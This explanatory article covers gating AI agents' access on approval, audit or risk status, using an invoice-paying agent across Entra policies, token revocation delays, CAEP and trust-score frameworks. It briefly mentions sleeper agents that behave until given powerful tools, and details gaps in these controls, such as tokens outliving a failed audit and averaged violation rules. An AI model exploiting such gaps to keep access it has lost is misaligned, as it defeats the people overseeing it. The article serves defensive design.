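# Making AI agents' access to resources depend on audit or compliance status

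## What does it mean to make an agent's access depend on its compliance status?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence. To be useful inside a company, it needs access to the company's data, accounts and software. Usually an administrator decides what the agent can reach, and that decision stands until somebody changes it. Status-based access adds the condition that the agent must remain compliant, which may mean that a reviewer has approved it, that it has passed an audit, or that its current risk score is low enough. If the agent stops meeting the condition, it loses some or all of its access without anyone having to rewrite its permissions.

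A gate is a rule that grants, limits or refuses an agent's access based on a recorded fact about its compliance, called a status signal. Identity services such as Microsoft Entra already apply gates to agents' accounts. Most of the more ambitious proposals date from 2025 and 2026 and have had little testing, though they rest on much older access-control ideas.

### One payment, from the agent to the payment system

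A company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, drafts payments for the finance staff to release, and pays sums under 500 dollars on its own. It has its own account, called its agent identity, which the company's systems use to recognise it, give it permissions and log its actions. When a 180-dollar invoice arrives from the firm that services the coffee machines, the model behind the agent picks the payment tool and fills in the payee, the amount and a reference.

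The request first goes to an enforcement point, a component in front of the payment system that can allow or block traffic. The enforcement point passes the request to a decision point, which looks up the agent's identity and status signals, applies the company's rule, and approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the agent receives an access token, a short-lived credential for the payment system alone, and the payment goes through. Otherwise, the enforcement point blocks the request before it reaches the payment system.

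This layout follows *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Zero trust" is a security model in which no person, machine or program is trusted just because it is inside the company network. *Zero Trust Architecture* splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by issuing the session credential and telling the enforcement point to open or close the path. The administrator can also close a path it opened earlier, which matters when an agent's status lapses halfway through a job.

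The enforcement point's location greatly affects what an agent can reach after passing it. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport terminal, where passengers are screened at a checkpoint and everyone near the boarding gates is then trusted. If a company puts a single checkpoint in front of its whole finance network, an invoice agent that passes it to look up a supplier's address can also reach the payment system. They recommend moving the checkpoint as close to each resource as possible.

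Even a checkpoint in front of the payment system can be too coarse. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a network rule that lets an agent reach a payment interface doesn't determine which payments it may make. In their design, the agent submits each proposed action to the decision point before the action takes effect. The decision point also checks a kill switch every time, so a revoked agent stops at its next action rather than when its credential expires. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds such software. The system they describe is in a few private pilots, and they state that the paper is not an evaluation.

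### The four parts of a gate

A full description of a gate includes whose status the decision point checks, what evidence that status is based on, what rule the decision point applies to it, and what happens as a result.

For the invoice agent, the compliance status could be that of the agent's account, the software version, the machine that runs it, or the firm that supplies the model. These are easy to confuse. Rose and colleagues treat the requester as a combination of user, application and device, so a healthy machine can still be running an application that nobody approved. Similarly, a certificate held by the model supplier is evidence about the supplier. The finance department can learn little from it about an agent that the company's own staff built from that model, a prompt and half a dozen tools.

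*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), another NIST publication, suggests recording how far to trust the authority behind a compliance record, how fresh the record is, and how often somebody validates it. A decision point can take these measures into account. A record that reads "approved by the head of payments on 3 March, for version 12" gives a rule more to check than one that reads only "approved".

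Rose and colleagues describe two main kinds of access rule. A criteria-based rule grants access only if every condition holds. Under a score-based rule, the decision point weighs all the inputs into one confidence level and compares it with a threshold for the resource. An agent whose approval has lapsed will always fail a criteria-based rule that requires approval, but under a score-based rule a clean activity log can outweigh the lapse unless whoever sets the weights prevents it.

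As for what follows, a gate can do more than open or shut. It can allow the request, limit it (reading a file but not changing it, say), require a person's approval, or refuse. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of agents, propose a formula that yields graded outcomes of this sort. For an action *a* they define a safety margin

$$SMR(a) = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

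where $T_B$ is trust in the information that the agent has taken in, $T_I$ is trust in the plan it has formed, and $R_P$ is the potential destructiveness of the action. Above an upper threshold the action proceeds, below a lower one the system blocks it, and in between a person must confirm.

In an invented example, $T_B$ is 0.9, $T_I$ is 0.8, and the thresholds are 1 and 1.5. Reading an invoice has a risk of 0.2 and scores 3.6, so the system allows it. Making a payment has a risk of 0.6 and scores 1.2, so it waits for a clerk. If the agent then opens an email from an unknown sender and $T_B$ falls to 0.5, the system still allows reading, which scores 2.0, but refuses the payment, which scores about 0.67. Somebody has to supply these numbers, which is difficult because neither trust in a plan nor the destructiveness of a payment has a natural unit.

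In a complete gate for the invoice agent, the decision point might read the status of the agent's account from the approval register and the monitoring system. If the approval is current and the risk score is low, the agent may pay sums under 500 dollars. If the score is raised, the agent may only draft payments for a clerk to release. Without a current approval, the agent has no access.

### Approvals, audit results and live scores

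A reviewer's approval records that someone with the authority to accept the invoice agent for a particular purpose did so after looking at the agent or a description of it. This establishes who is responsible for letting the agent in, which is useful to know after a bad payment. It does not establish how the agent behaves, and the label is the same whether the reviewer spent a week on the question or rushed to clear a queue.

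An audit result, or a certificate based on one, provides more information because an auditor has compared the agent with stated requirements. For example, an auditor might give the invoice agent a hundred test invoices, twenty of them forged, and find that it pays none of the forgeries. This is evidence about how the tested configuration handles forged invoices, but not about whether it leaks suppliers' bank details. The evidence also describes past behavior and becomes outdated over time.

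Scores computed from live behaviour are at least current. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day; a system that tracks history can raise an alert when the count passes 100. A burst of night-time payments to new payees could lower the invoice agent's score in the same way. But these scores measure departure from a pattern, and the pattern may have been wrong from the start. An agent that has overpaid one supplier by two per cent since its first day would look normal. A new agent has no pattern to compare against, and a busy quarter-end can look like an attack. A good score also does not show that the agent complies with any requirements unless somebody has built those requirements into the score.

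### How a status gate differs from other controls

In the 180-dollar payment example, a fixed permission would let the invoice agent use the payment system because somebody once granted it the right. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) explains that in the classic model of access control, such a right allows repeated access until someone explicitly revokes it.

A filter on single actions checks the payment itself, such as whether the payee is on the supplier list and the amount is under the limit, so it gives the same result whatever the agent's record. Where a person approves each step, a clerk checks every payment before it goes out. Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, a blog post from an access software vendor, recommends confirmation by a person or a deterministic check for payments, refunds and code releases.

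A status gate checks an agent's standing, so it blocks even proper payments from an agent whose approval has lapsed. It also lets through improper payments from an agent in good standing, unless another control catches them. Shi and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what the text it reads has led it to do. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, observe that individually permitted steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. Ten payments of 490 dollars to one supplier would be an example. The gate is therefore an addition to permissions, filters and human sign-off, and a poor substitute for any of them.

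### Where the idea comes from

Early systems kept a list of the people who could open each file. The owner assessed each person once, and Hu and colleagues note that people accumulated privileges if nobody later removed names from the list. Later systems attached privileges to roles, such as manager or analyst. This was easier to run, but it coped badly with conditions that change while a person's role stays the same.

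In their example, a hospital may want staff to open medical records only after recent training in the US rules on health data. If access depends only on roles, administrators end up creating many small, improvised roles. Attribute-based access control handles the case directly because the system compares attributes of the requester, the object and the circumstances with a policy at the moment of the request. When the training attribute changes, the next decision changes without an edit to the policy. This is effectively a compliance gate, applied to a nurse instead of an AI agent. The model already covers software requesters, on the principle that every operation a computer performs is on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority for it.

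Park and Sandhu had by then addressed a different weakness, which is that classic systems check before access begins but not during it. Usage control, their more general model, continues the checks during use. It also lets use change the attributes on which the decision depends, as when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance. Both features suit the invoice agent. If it starts a run of 300 payments and a reviewer withdraws its approval after the fortieth, an ongoing check would stop the other 260, which a check only at the start would let through. Each payment could also reduce the amount the agent may still spend that day.

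The closest everyday precedent is the health check on an office laptop. In a zero trust system, as Rose and colleagues describe it, monitoring software reports whether the requesting device has a patched operating system, unapproved programs or known vulnerabilities, and the company may refuse every connection from a device that falls short. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide built around commercial products, bases access on device health and the requester's identity, role, location and behaviour, with continuous reassessment while access lasts. The analogy with agents is limited because a program can read a laptop's patch level directly, whereas somebody has to judge whether an agent handles invoices properly before there is any compliance status to check.

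### Why agents strain these models

An agent's model chooses tools and composes their parameters at run time, so policy writers cannot list in advance what the agent will attempt, as they could for an ordinary program by reading its code. According to Auth0, teams that try to match roles to an agent's changing needs tend to give up and grant one oversized role that covers everything.

Shi and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt something outside its permissions. They construct an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if that program finishes. A perfect checker of agents could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, which has long been known to be impossible for a general method. Their conclusion that fixed permissions cannot govern agents seems too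 strong, because the proof only rules out a universal checker. An auditor can still learn useful things about a particular agent, and an enforcement point can still block the forbidden deletion when the agent attempts it. The proof does weaken the case for treating an audit certificate as a guarantee of future conduct.

Oswal and Cadeddu also write that anyone who can call the right programming interface can create an agent, and that an agent may exist for a single task. If a person must review each agent before it acts, the review either becomes a bottleneck or drives people to run agents outside the system. In practice, the approval has to attach to something that outlasts a single running copy, such as a version or a template. The gate also covers only agents that go through it under their own identity. If an agent uses an employee's login, every log records it as that employee, and the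 decision point checks the employee's status instead of the agent's. Delegation makes it harder still to tell whose status to check. Agents start subagents and give them credentials, and Kurtz and Krawiecka report that these chains seldom come with cryptographic proof of who trusted whom. If the invoice agent hands a payment to a subagent, someone must have decided beforehand which of the two needs the approval.

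Agents also change after the check. A laptop changes mostly when someone installs something on it, but an agent can behave differently because its supplier has routed requests to another model, a colleague has edited the prompt, or the text that describes a tool to the model has changed. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that a changed tool description alters behaviour without any change to the code. An agent with a compromised component would still identify itself correctly and request only permitted actions, and the log would be accurate. They concede that their own system would process its requests exactly as before. A gate that relies on the approval of version 12 therefore also needs attestation, signed evidence of which software and configuration is running, to confirm that the payment request comes from version 12.

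## How does an identity system refuse access to an unapproved agent?

Microsoft Entra ID stores companies' accounts for their staff and, more recently, their agents. Its policy engine, Conditional Access, can block an agent based on its approval label and risk level. Entra refuses an unapproved agent by not issuing it an access token, and a payment system that accepts only Entra's tokens then rejects the agent.

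### From the request to the token

Suppose the company has registered its payment system in Entra. Before the invoice agent can pay the coffee-machine firm, it must request a token from Entra. Microsoft says each token has exactly one subject (the identity that receives it) and one audience (the resource it gives access to). Entra finds the policies that cover this subject and audience, and issues the token only if the agent meets their requirements. The agent then presents the token to the payment system, which validates it and uses the signed statements inside, called claims, to decide what the agent may do.

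Each token opens one resource, so an agent that reads a mailbox and makes payments needs two. Entra can issue the mailbox token and refuse the payment token. This is close to the checkpoint in front of each resource that Rose and colleagues recommend. But the token doesn't depend on the payment amount, so the payment system or a filter in front of it has to enforce the 500-dollar limit.

Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless a policy blocks unapproved agents. A company that wants a compliance gate therefore has to block all agents first and then make exceptions.

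### A policy that reads the approval label

Entra lets administrators attach labels of their own devising, called custom security attributes, to agents and to resources. Microsoft's example is an attribute named AgentApprovalStatus, with the values New, In_Review, HR_Approved, Finance_Approved and IT_Approved. A policy for the invoice agent could use it like this:

- Applies to: all agent identities
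- Except: agents whose AgentApprovalStatus contains Finance_Approved
- Resources: the payment system and the supplier records
- Result: block
- Mode: report-only at first, then on

This policy only blocks access, so an approved agent still needs an ordinary permission to use the payment system. The policy blocks any agent without a label, including a new one that somebody forgot to label. An agent that only the HR department has approved can't reach the finance systems either.

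Labeling resources makes access policies easier to maintain. Microsoft's *Deploy Attribute-Based Conditional Access Policies for Agents* recommends policies that match the agent's label to a label on the resource. When the company buys a second payment tool and labels it as a finance resource, the existing policy can cover it without changes.

Microsoft advises administrators to start with report-only mode, in which Entra logs what the policy would have done without blocking anyone. It would make sense for a finance department to keep the policy in this mode through a month-end, when a forgotten reconciliation agent might show up in the log.

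The label is the weak point because Entra only compares an attribute's text with the text in a policy, and the label Finance_Approved doesn't include a version number. If an audit at 10:05 finds the agent paying forged invoices, the label stays the same until a person or a script changes it. The company itself has to build the link between the audit and the label.

Administrators can also exempt a whole class of agents. Every agent identity in Entra is created from a blueprint, a template that defines its configuration. A policy applied to a blueprint covers all agent identities created from it, including future ones, so a new agent from an approved blueprint passes the access check without individual review.

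### Adding a block on high risk

The second policy uses the risk level that another Microsoft service, Entra ID Protection, assigns to each agent. Microsoft's template blocks every agent identity with a high risk level from all resources. This policy needs a more expensive licence than the approval policy.

ID Protection works out a baseline of the agent's normal activity and then watches for departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections that can raise the risk level:

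- the agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use
- it signs in far more often than usual
- it tries and fails to reach resources it has no right to
- it signs in on behalf of a user whose own account is at risk
- an administrator confirms that somebody has compromised it
- its activity matches attack patterns that Microsoft knows from elsewhere

All six are "offline" detections, which means that ID Protection computes them after the sign-in. The suspicious sign-in goes through, and the policy blocks a later one. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's overview page. According to EntraDiff's *Conditional Access*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, that page now lists "real-time risk information" among the signals that determine access.

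The detections flag signs that an account has been stolen or misused, so an agent can fail its audit without its risk level rising. An agent with a perfect audit may also start to query unfamiliar systems because somebody has stolen its credentials. These two cases are a good reason to have both policies. Microsoft points out that unless a policy acts on the risk level, Entra records that the agent is at high risk but keeps issuing tokens to it.

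Either policy can block a request, so a low risk level can't make up for a missing approval, just as under the criteria-based rule described earlier.

When an agent acts under its own identity, a policy can restrict it only by blocking access. To let a medium-risk agent draft payments but not make them, the company could register the drafting tool and the payment tool as separate resources. One policy would block high-risk agents from both tools, and another would block medium-risk agents from the payment tool alone.

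### Whose status Entra checks

Both policies are written for an agent that signs in as itself. Agents can reach resources in two other ways, and Entra checks a different account in each.

| How the agent gets access | Whose status Entra checks | What a policy can require |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user's | Multi-factor login, a compliant device, action to clear a user's risk |
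| As itself | The agent identity's | Nothing the agent could supply; the policy blocks or doesn't |
| Through its own user account | That user account's | A compliant device or network if the agent runs on a managed machine; otherwise the policy blocks or doesn't |

In the on-behalf-of pattern, a clerk signs in to the invoice agent and asks it to pay a bill. The agent can't reuse the clerk's original token, which was made for the agent application, so it exchanges that token for a new one whose audience is the payment system. The subject of the new token is still the clerk, and Microsoft states that policies in this flow cover users, not agent identities. An agent labeled In_Review can therefore still reach the payment system through any clerk who has the right to use that system and has given the agent that right. If the company wants to require approval here too, it has to check the agent's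 approval elsewhere, for example in the agent application or at the payment system.

When the agent works overnight with nobody signed in, it asks for a token under its own identity, and both policies apply as written.

The remaining pattern is for agents that work like a member of staff, with a mailbox and a place in the team chat. An administrator creates a user account and links it to the agent identity, and Entra issues tokens to the user account. Policies that target agent identities don't apply to that account. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, policies for "all users" don't apply to it either. If the invoice agent reads its mail through a user account and pays under its own identity, the company needs to write each policy twice and keep both labels up to date.

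### Which checks an agent can pass

Conditional Access usually gives employees a way to regain access. Someone who signs in from an unusual place can enter a code from their phone and continue. An unattended agent has no phone and nobody to prompt, so Microsoft makes blocking the only option for agent identities. Multi-factor authentication does work when an agent acts on behalf of a user, but the user completes it, so it verifies the user's identity and provides no evidence about the agent.

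Microsoft's device rules for agents changed during 2026. An earlier guide, *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, listed agent risk as the only condition and blocking as the only control. It ruled out multi-factor login and device compliance for agents. A post on Microsoft Tech Community also described the controls as "very limited" compared with those for people. Newer documentation allows a device check for agents with their own user accounts, though several of the options involved are still in preview.

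The check makes sense for agents that operate a desktop, clicking through programs as a person would. These agents typically run on Windows 365 Cloud PCs for Agents, which are Windows machines in Microsoft's cloud. A company manages these machines with Intune, Microsoft's device management service, which can report whether they meet the company's requirements, as it does for employees' laptops. Microsoft says these Cloud PCs are currently the only machines for agents that support the enrolment the check depends on.

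Most of the difficulty comes from agents that have no machine of their own. If the invoice agent runs directly in cloud infrastructure and a policy requires a compliant device, Entra will block the agent, and nothing the agent or its owners do can meet the requirement. Administrators can avoid this with a condition that limits the policy to sessions started from a managed machine. The policy then doesn't apply to the cloud-run agent, so another policy has to cover it.

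### Why access outlasts a failed status

Entra evaluates its policies when it issues or refreshes a token, and by default a token lasts about an hour. Say the invoice agent gets a token for the payment system at 10:00, good until 11:00. At 10:05 it fails its audit, and a script changes its label to In_Review in the same minute. The agent keeps its access for another 55 minutes. If it makes a payment every five minutes, it makes 11 more payments, worth up to 5,500 dollars.

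The payment system can't detect changes to the account after 10:00 because it checks the token without contacting Entra. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the German security company ERNW, explains that Entra's tokens are self-contained, so the resource checks the signature and expiry time itself. According to the analysis, a token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables a user's account.

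Slow paperwork adds to this. If $t_f$ is the time of the failed audit, $t_r$ the time when somebody changes the label, and $L$ the lifetime of a token, then

$$t_r - t_f \;\le\; \text{delay} \;<\; (t_r - t_f) + L$$

assuming that the agent always holds a valid token and that Entra reads the new label at once. Suppose that the auditor emails the result and an administrator changes the label at 11:02. The agent renewed its token at 11:00, two minutes too early, and can go on paying until noon. The delay is now 115 minutes, more than half of it due to the email.

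Microsoft tried making tokens expire sooner, but found that this made services less reliable for users "without eliminating risks". Alternatively, the resource can check each token with the issuer when it receives it. OAuth 2.0, the standard that governs these tokens, defines a way to do this called introspection, but Entra doesn't support it. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra round trip for every request would add too much overhead at scale. That is persuasive for a mail service with an enormous number of requests, but much less so for an agent that makes a payment every five minutes. The design by Oswal and Cadeddu accepts this overhead and consults the decision point before every action.

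### Cutting a token short

With Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), Entra notifies the resource of important events. For a person's account, these events are disabling or deleting the account, changing its password, turning on multi-factor login, revoking its sessions, and ID Protection detecting high risk. The resource then rejects the token, even though it hasn't expired, and returns a claim challenge, a message instructing the client program to request a new token from Entra. Entra evaluates everything again and can refuse the request.

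Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delays for user accounts on four services, with three runs for each combination of service and event:

| Service or event | Time until the service rejected the token |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | a few seconds to several minutes |
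| High user risk | often 2 to 5 minutes, even on the fast services |
| Move outside a permitted network | immediate |

As ERNW says, three runs are too few for a guarantee. One result is also puzzling because, according to Microsoft's documentation, SharePoint doesn't support the user-risk event. But the results are clear enough to show that CAE, where it works, cuts the delay in revoking access from roughly an hour to minutes.

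Few resources support CAE. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own resources, and only 33 of them carried the marker that shows support. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and Azure Storage showed no sign of it. Coverage is growing, and *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) lists Azure DevOps as a 2025 addition and Power Platform as one from August 2026. But other companies have no public interface for adding CAE to their own products, and an invoice agent's payment system is quite likely to be one of those products. Even when a resource supports CAE, the client program has to request a CAE token, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often didn't.

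Support for software accounts is narrower still. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data. The feature responds to three events: an administrator disables the account, somebody deletes it, or ID Protection rates its risk as high. The page covers service principals, the type of account from which agent identities derive, but doesn't mention agent identities, so it is unclear whether the feature applies to them. Even if it does, setting the invoice agent to In_Review would not invalidate a token the agent already holds, because a changed approval label isn't one of the three events.

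To stop the agent at 10:05, an administrator has to do more than change the label. The administrator can mark the account as compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how this triggers CAE for an ordinary application. For an agent, the same step sets the risk level to high, which activates the second policy. But it records a failed audit as a break-in, and somebody has to clear the flag later. Disabling the agent is more accurate, but it stops all of the agent's work, including harmless tasks like reading invoices. Neither step immediately cuts off access to a payment system that doesn't respond to CAE events, so the administrator has to remove the agent's permission in that system or wait until 11:00.

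CAE can also lengthen the delay. Because events can end access early, Entra may issue CAE tokens that last up to 28 hours. ERNW saw these longer lifetimes on 7 of the 33 resources. If an agent received a 28-hour token at 10:00 and its label changed at 10:05, the token could in principle work until 14:00 the next day, because the label change doesn't trigger an event that ends access. For people's accounts, a policy that sets how often users must sign in returns the lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes, but Microsoft doesn't list that setting among the controls for agents.

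### Shared Signals and CAEP

Microsoft based CAE on an open standard meant to let systems from different companies warn each other in the same way. The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for identity standards, approved the final versions in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system, the transmitter, delivers security events to another, the receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those events mean. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) refers to access for "human or robotic users".

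The receiver decides how to respond to an event, and it can reduce access instead of ending it. Several event types could report the invoice agent's failed audit. A session-revoked event would signal the payment system to stop honouring the agent's current session, and it can include a reason. In the specification's example (OpenID Foundation, 2025), the reason given to administrators is a policy violation, and the reason given to the user is that a device is "no longer compliant". A token-claims-change event would indicate that a claim inside the token is out of date. If the company had put the approval status into the token as a claim, this event could notify the payment system at 10:05 that Finance_Approved no longer held, and the payment system could then restrict the agent to drafts.

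This works only if the company's approval register sends the event and the payment system receives it and acts on it. The standard doesn't require any supplier to do so. Two products can also implement the standard in incompatible ways, so the OpenID Foundation is writing an interoperability profile with a minimum set of features. The July 2026 draft (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes uses for three events: a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in a device's compliance. It doesn't include a change to a token's claims, so a company that relies on the profile would do better to report the failed audit as a revoked session.

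The profile isn't finished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text in response to reviewers' comments and restart the reviews, first for 15 days within the group and then for 60 days in public. In the meantime, a company that can't accept 55 minutes of payments after a failed audit can have its payment system look up the agent's approval before each payment rather than rely on the token.

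## How can an agent's privileges rise and fall with its record?

Several designs from 2026 move an agent up or down a scale of privileges as its record improves or worsens, whereas Entra either issues a token or refuses one. A new invoice agent might only read invoices at first, then start drafting payments. After some weeks of good drafts, it could pay small bills on its own, and a few bad payments would send it back to drafting.

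The designs differ in who or what changes an agent's privileges. In the Agentic Trust Framework, people promote the agent. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit bases most changes on a running score, and Trust-Gated Capability Control uses a formula that recomputes the agent's access after every interaction.

### Promotion by sign-off

The Agentic Trust Framework is an open specification for companies that run agents. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a summary by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes its four levels, which are named after jobs. An Intern can only read and report. A Junior recommends actions, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards, while a Principal runs a whole domain and passes only unusual cases to people. The invoice agent works like a Senior for sums under 500 dollars and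 like a Junior for anything larger.

To move up, an agent has to pass five promotion tests, which the framework calls gates. They cover performance, security, business value, incidents and sign-off. The main requirements are:

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Availability | Security checks | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No threshold | Over 99% | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Technical owner, business owner |
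| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Over 99.5% | Also a penetration test | Also the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | Also adversarial testing | Also the risk committee |

Every promotion also requires that the agent has had no critical incidents at its current level and that its measures of success have a baseline. From Senior upwards, somebody must also calculate the return on investment, find the root cause of any earlier incident and verify the repair. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to rise from Intern to Principal.

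For a Junior agent, accuracy means the share of its recommendations that people accept. This is a sensible measure if the clerks check the drafts properly. But if they are busy and approve drafts without checking them, the agent's measured accuracy approaches 100% however good or bad the drafts are. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue as a main risk at this level.

The performance test sets a minimum number of weeks but no minimum number of cases. An agent that gets 90% of its drafts right should fail. If it drafts 20 payments in four weeks, it has to get all 20 right to exceed 95%, and it has about a 12% chance of doing so. If it drafts 200, its chance of passing is below 0.5%.

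An agent loses privileges faster than it gains them. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal, and the framework calls for a fallback to a lower level when problems arise. It also calls for a circuit breaker that halts an agent after repeated failures and a kill switch that works in under a second. The demotion rule, as the Cloud Security Alliance states it, doesn't define "significant" or specify how far the agent drops. A Principal that pays one forged invoice might drop to Senior, where it could still pay 490 dollars unattended, or all the way to Intern.

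The evidence so far is an anecdote from the Cloud Security Alliance about an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team introduced an agent after an automated workflow with too many privileges had nearly caused an incident. The agent spent two weeks reading and summarising, then four weeks proposing fixes, and people approved more than 95% of its proposals unchanged. The Alliance doesn't give the number of proposals. The anecdote ends with the agent still a Junior, so it provides little evidence about the two levels at which an agent acts without prior approval. MassiveScale.AI, which hosts the specification, also offers training and certification in it.

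### A running score

Microsoft's toolkit is open-source software that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them before they take effect. The argument for scoring in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the announcement from April 2026, is that a simple division into trusted and untrusted agents doesn't fit systems that change constantly. The toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000, and the score determines the agent's ring, a level of privilege modelled on the ones that processors use to separate the core of an operating system from ordinary programs. On a Microsoft blog, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes four rings:

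| Ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 400 | Read, inside a sandbox |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Use more powerful tools, coordinate with other agents |
| 0 | 900 and above | Everything, including changing the policies |

Companies can change the thresholds and the number of rings. The formal specification, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, defines the rings differently. It reserves Ring 0 for the system, allows irreversible actions in Ring 1 and limits Ring 2 to reversible ones. This suits the invoice agent better, since a clerk can delete a draft payment but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The agent could draft payments in Ring 2 but would need Ring 1, which starts at 700 in mosiddi's version, to send them.

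Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives a formula for the score:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,C + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,B + 0.15\,I$$

$C$ measures compliance with policy, $S$ success at tasks, $B$ the absence of anomalies, and $I$ the state of the agent's identity, including valid credentials and a verified sponsor (the human accountable for the agent). Each runs from 0 to 1000. With these weights, an agent that breaks no rules, shows no anomalies and has a full identity score gets 750, enough for Ring 1, even if it fails every task.

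The penalties also seem the wrong way round for a finance department, because the invoice agent loses more points for failing to process a blurred invoice than for breaking a payment rule. A policy violation takes 50 points off $C$, which lowers the total by 17.5. A failed task takes 100 points off $S$, which lowers the total by 25, or by more if the task was in production.

An agent's score also falls while it is idle. mosiddi explains that trust has to be demonstrated continually, so a silent agent gradually becomes untrusted. The toolkit's documentation gives two different rates for this decay. In the calibration guide, an agent loses nothing during its first seven idle days, then 2 points a day down to a floor. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, sets the loss at 2 points an hour. If the invoice agent has a score of 720 and the company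 closes for ten days, its score drops to 714 under the guide's rule and 240 under the tutorial's. By default, the toolkit's scoring service revokes an agent that falls below 300.

The two documents differ on other points as well:

| | Calibration guide | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Four, with policy compliance at 35% | Five, with policy compliance at 25% |
| Starting score | 600 with a verified sponsor, 450 without, 200 if somebody finds the agent running unregistered | 500 |
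| "Standard" tier begins at | 500 | 400 |
| End of a quarantine | A person reinstates the agent with a score of 300 | Automatic after 15 minutes |

In mosiddi's account, new agents start in Ring 3, the ring for scores below 400. An agent with a verified sponsor would start in Ring 2 if its company followed the calibration guide.

The tutorial's scheme also treats finishing a task as evidence of good conduct. A completed task raises both the compliance and output-quality components, while a failed one lowers only output quality because, Microsoft reasons, an agent can fail while following every policy. But an agent can also violate a policy in completing a task. If it pays a forged invoice and the bank accepts the payment, a program that reports this as a success also raises the agent's compliance component.

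An agent can also lose points because of another agent's conduct. In the tutorial's example, when one agent loses 50 points for a policy violation, an agent that works with it loses 7.5.

### The 99% rule

The toolkit also has a rule that applies however high an agent's score is. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, mosiddi writes, the system automatically restricts what the agent can do until it recovers. The rule comes from the practice of giving an online service an error budget, the amount of failure its operators tolerate before they stop making changes and fix the problems.

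Suppose the invoice agent has taken 200 actions, three of them violations. Its compliance rate is 98.5%, so the system restricts it. If it then performs 100 harmless reads, its rate over all 300 actions returns to 99% and the restriction can end, although nobody has looked at why it broke the payment rules. Whether this happens depends on which actions the company counts and over what period.

Because the rule uses a percentage, a busy agent can do a good deal of damage without triggering it. In a day of 1,000 actions, mostly reads, ten improper payments of 490 dollars would leave the rate at exactly 99%, which is still acceptable. Averaging makes sense for a website, where a minute of downtime does about the same harm whenever it occurs, but the invoice agent's actions range from opening an email to sending money abroad. In Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*,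 a single unauthorised financial transaction can count as a critical incident that needs a response within an hour. A company that uses the 99% rule for payments should probably count payments separately and treat one serious violation as enough to trigger the rule.

### A score tied to its weakest part

An average can hide a bad component, as with the agent that fails every task and scores 750. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a score that stays close to its lowest component. The proposal is aimed at sleeper agents, which cooperate until they have powerful tools and then do harm while still seeming agreeable. A gate based only on agreeableness would not restrict such an agent's access.

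Their controller keeps five trust values, called layers, for each agent. The epistemic layer covers whether the agent's assertions are reliable. The others cover its behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and institutional governance. After each interaction, the controller checks every layer and records a pass or a failure for each.

Each layer has two running totals, $a$ for passes and $b$ for failures. Before adding anything, the controller multiplies both by a forgetting factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. A pass then adds 1 to $a$, and a failure adds a weight $w$ to $b$. Trust in the layer is

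$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Nipu and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.985$ and $w = 3$ in their simulation. An agent with a long record might have $a = 60$ and $b = 20$, which gives a trust of 0.75. One more failure lowers it to 0.72, while one more pass raises it only to 0.753. Trust changes more when the record is shorter. An agent with $a = 9$ and $b = 3$ also has a trust of 0.75, but a single failure lowers it to 0.60.

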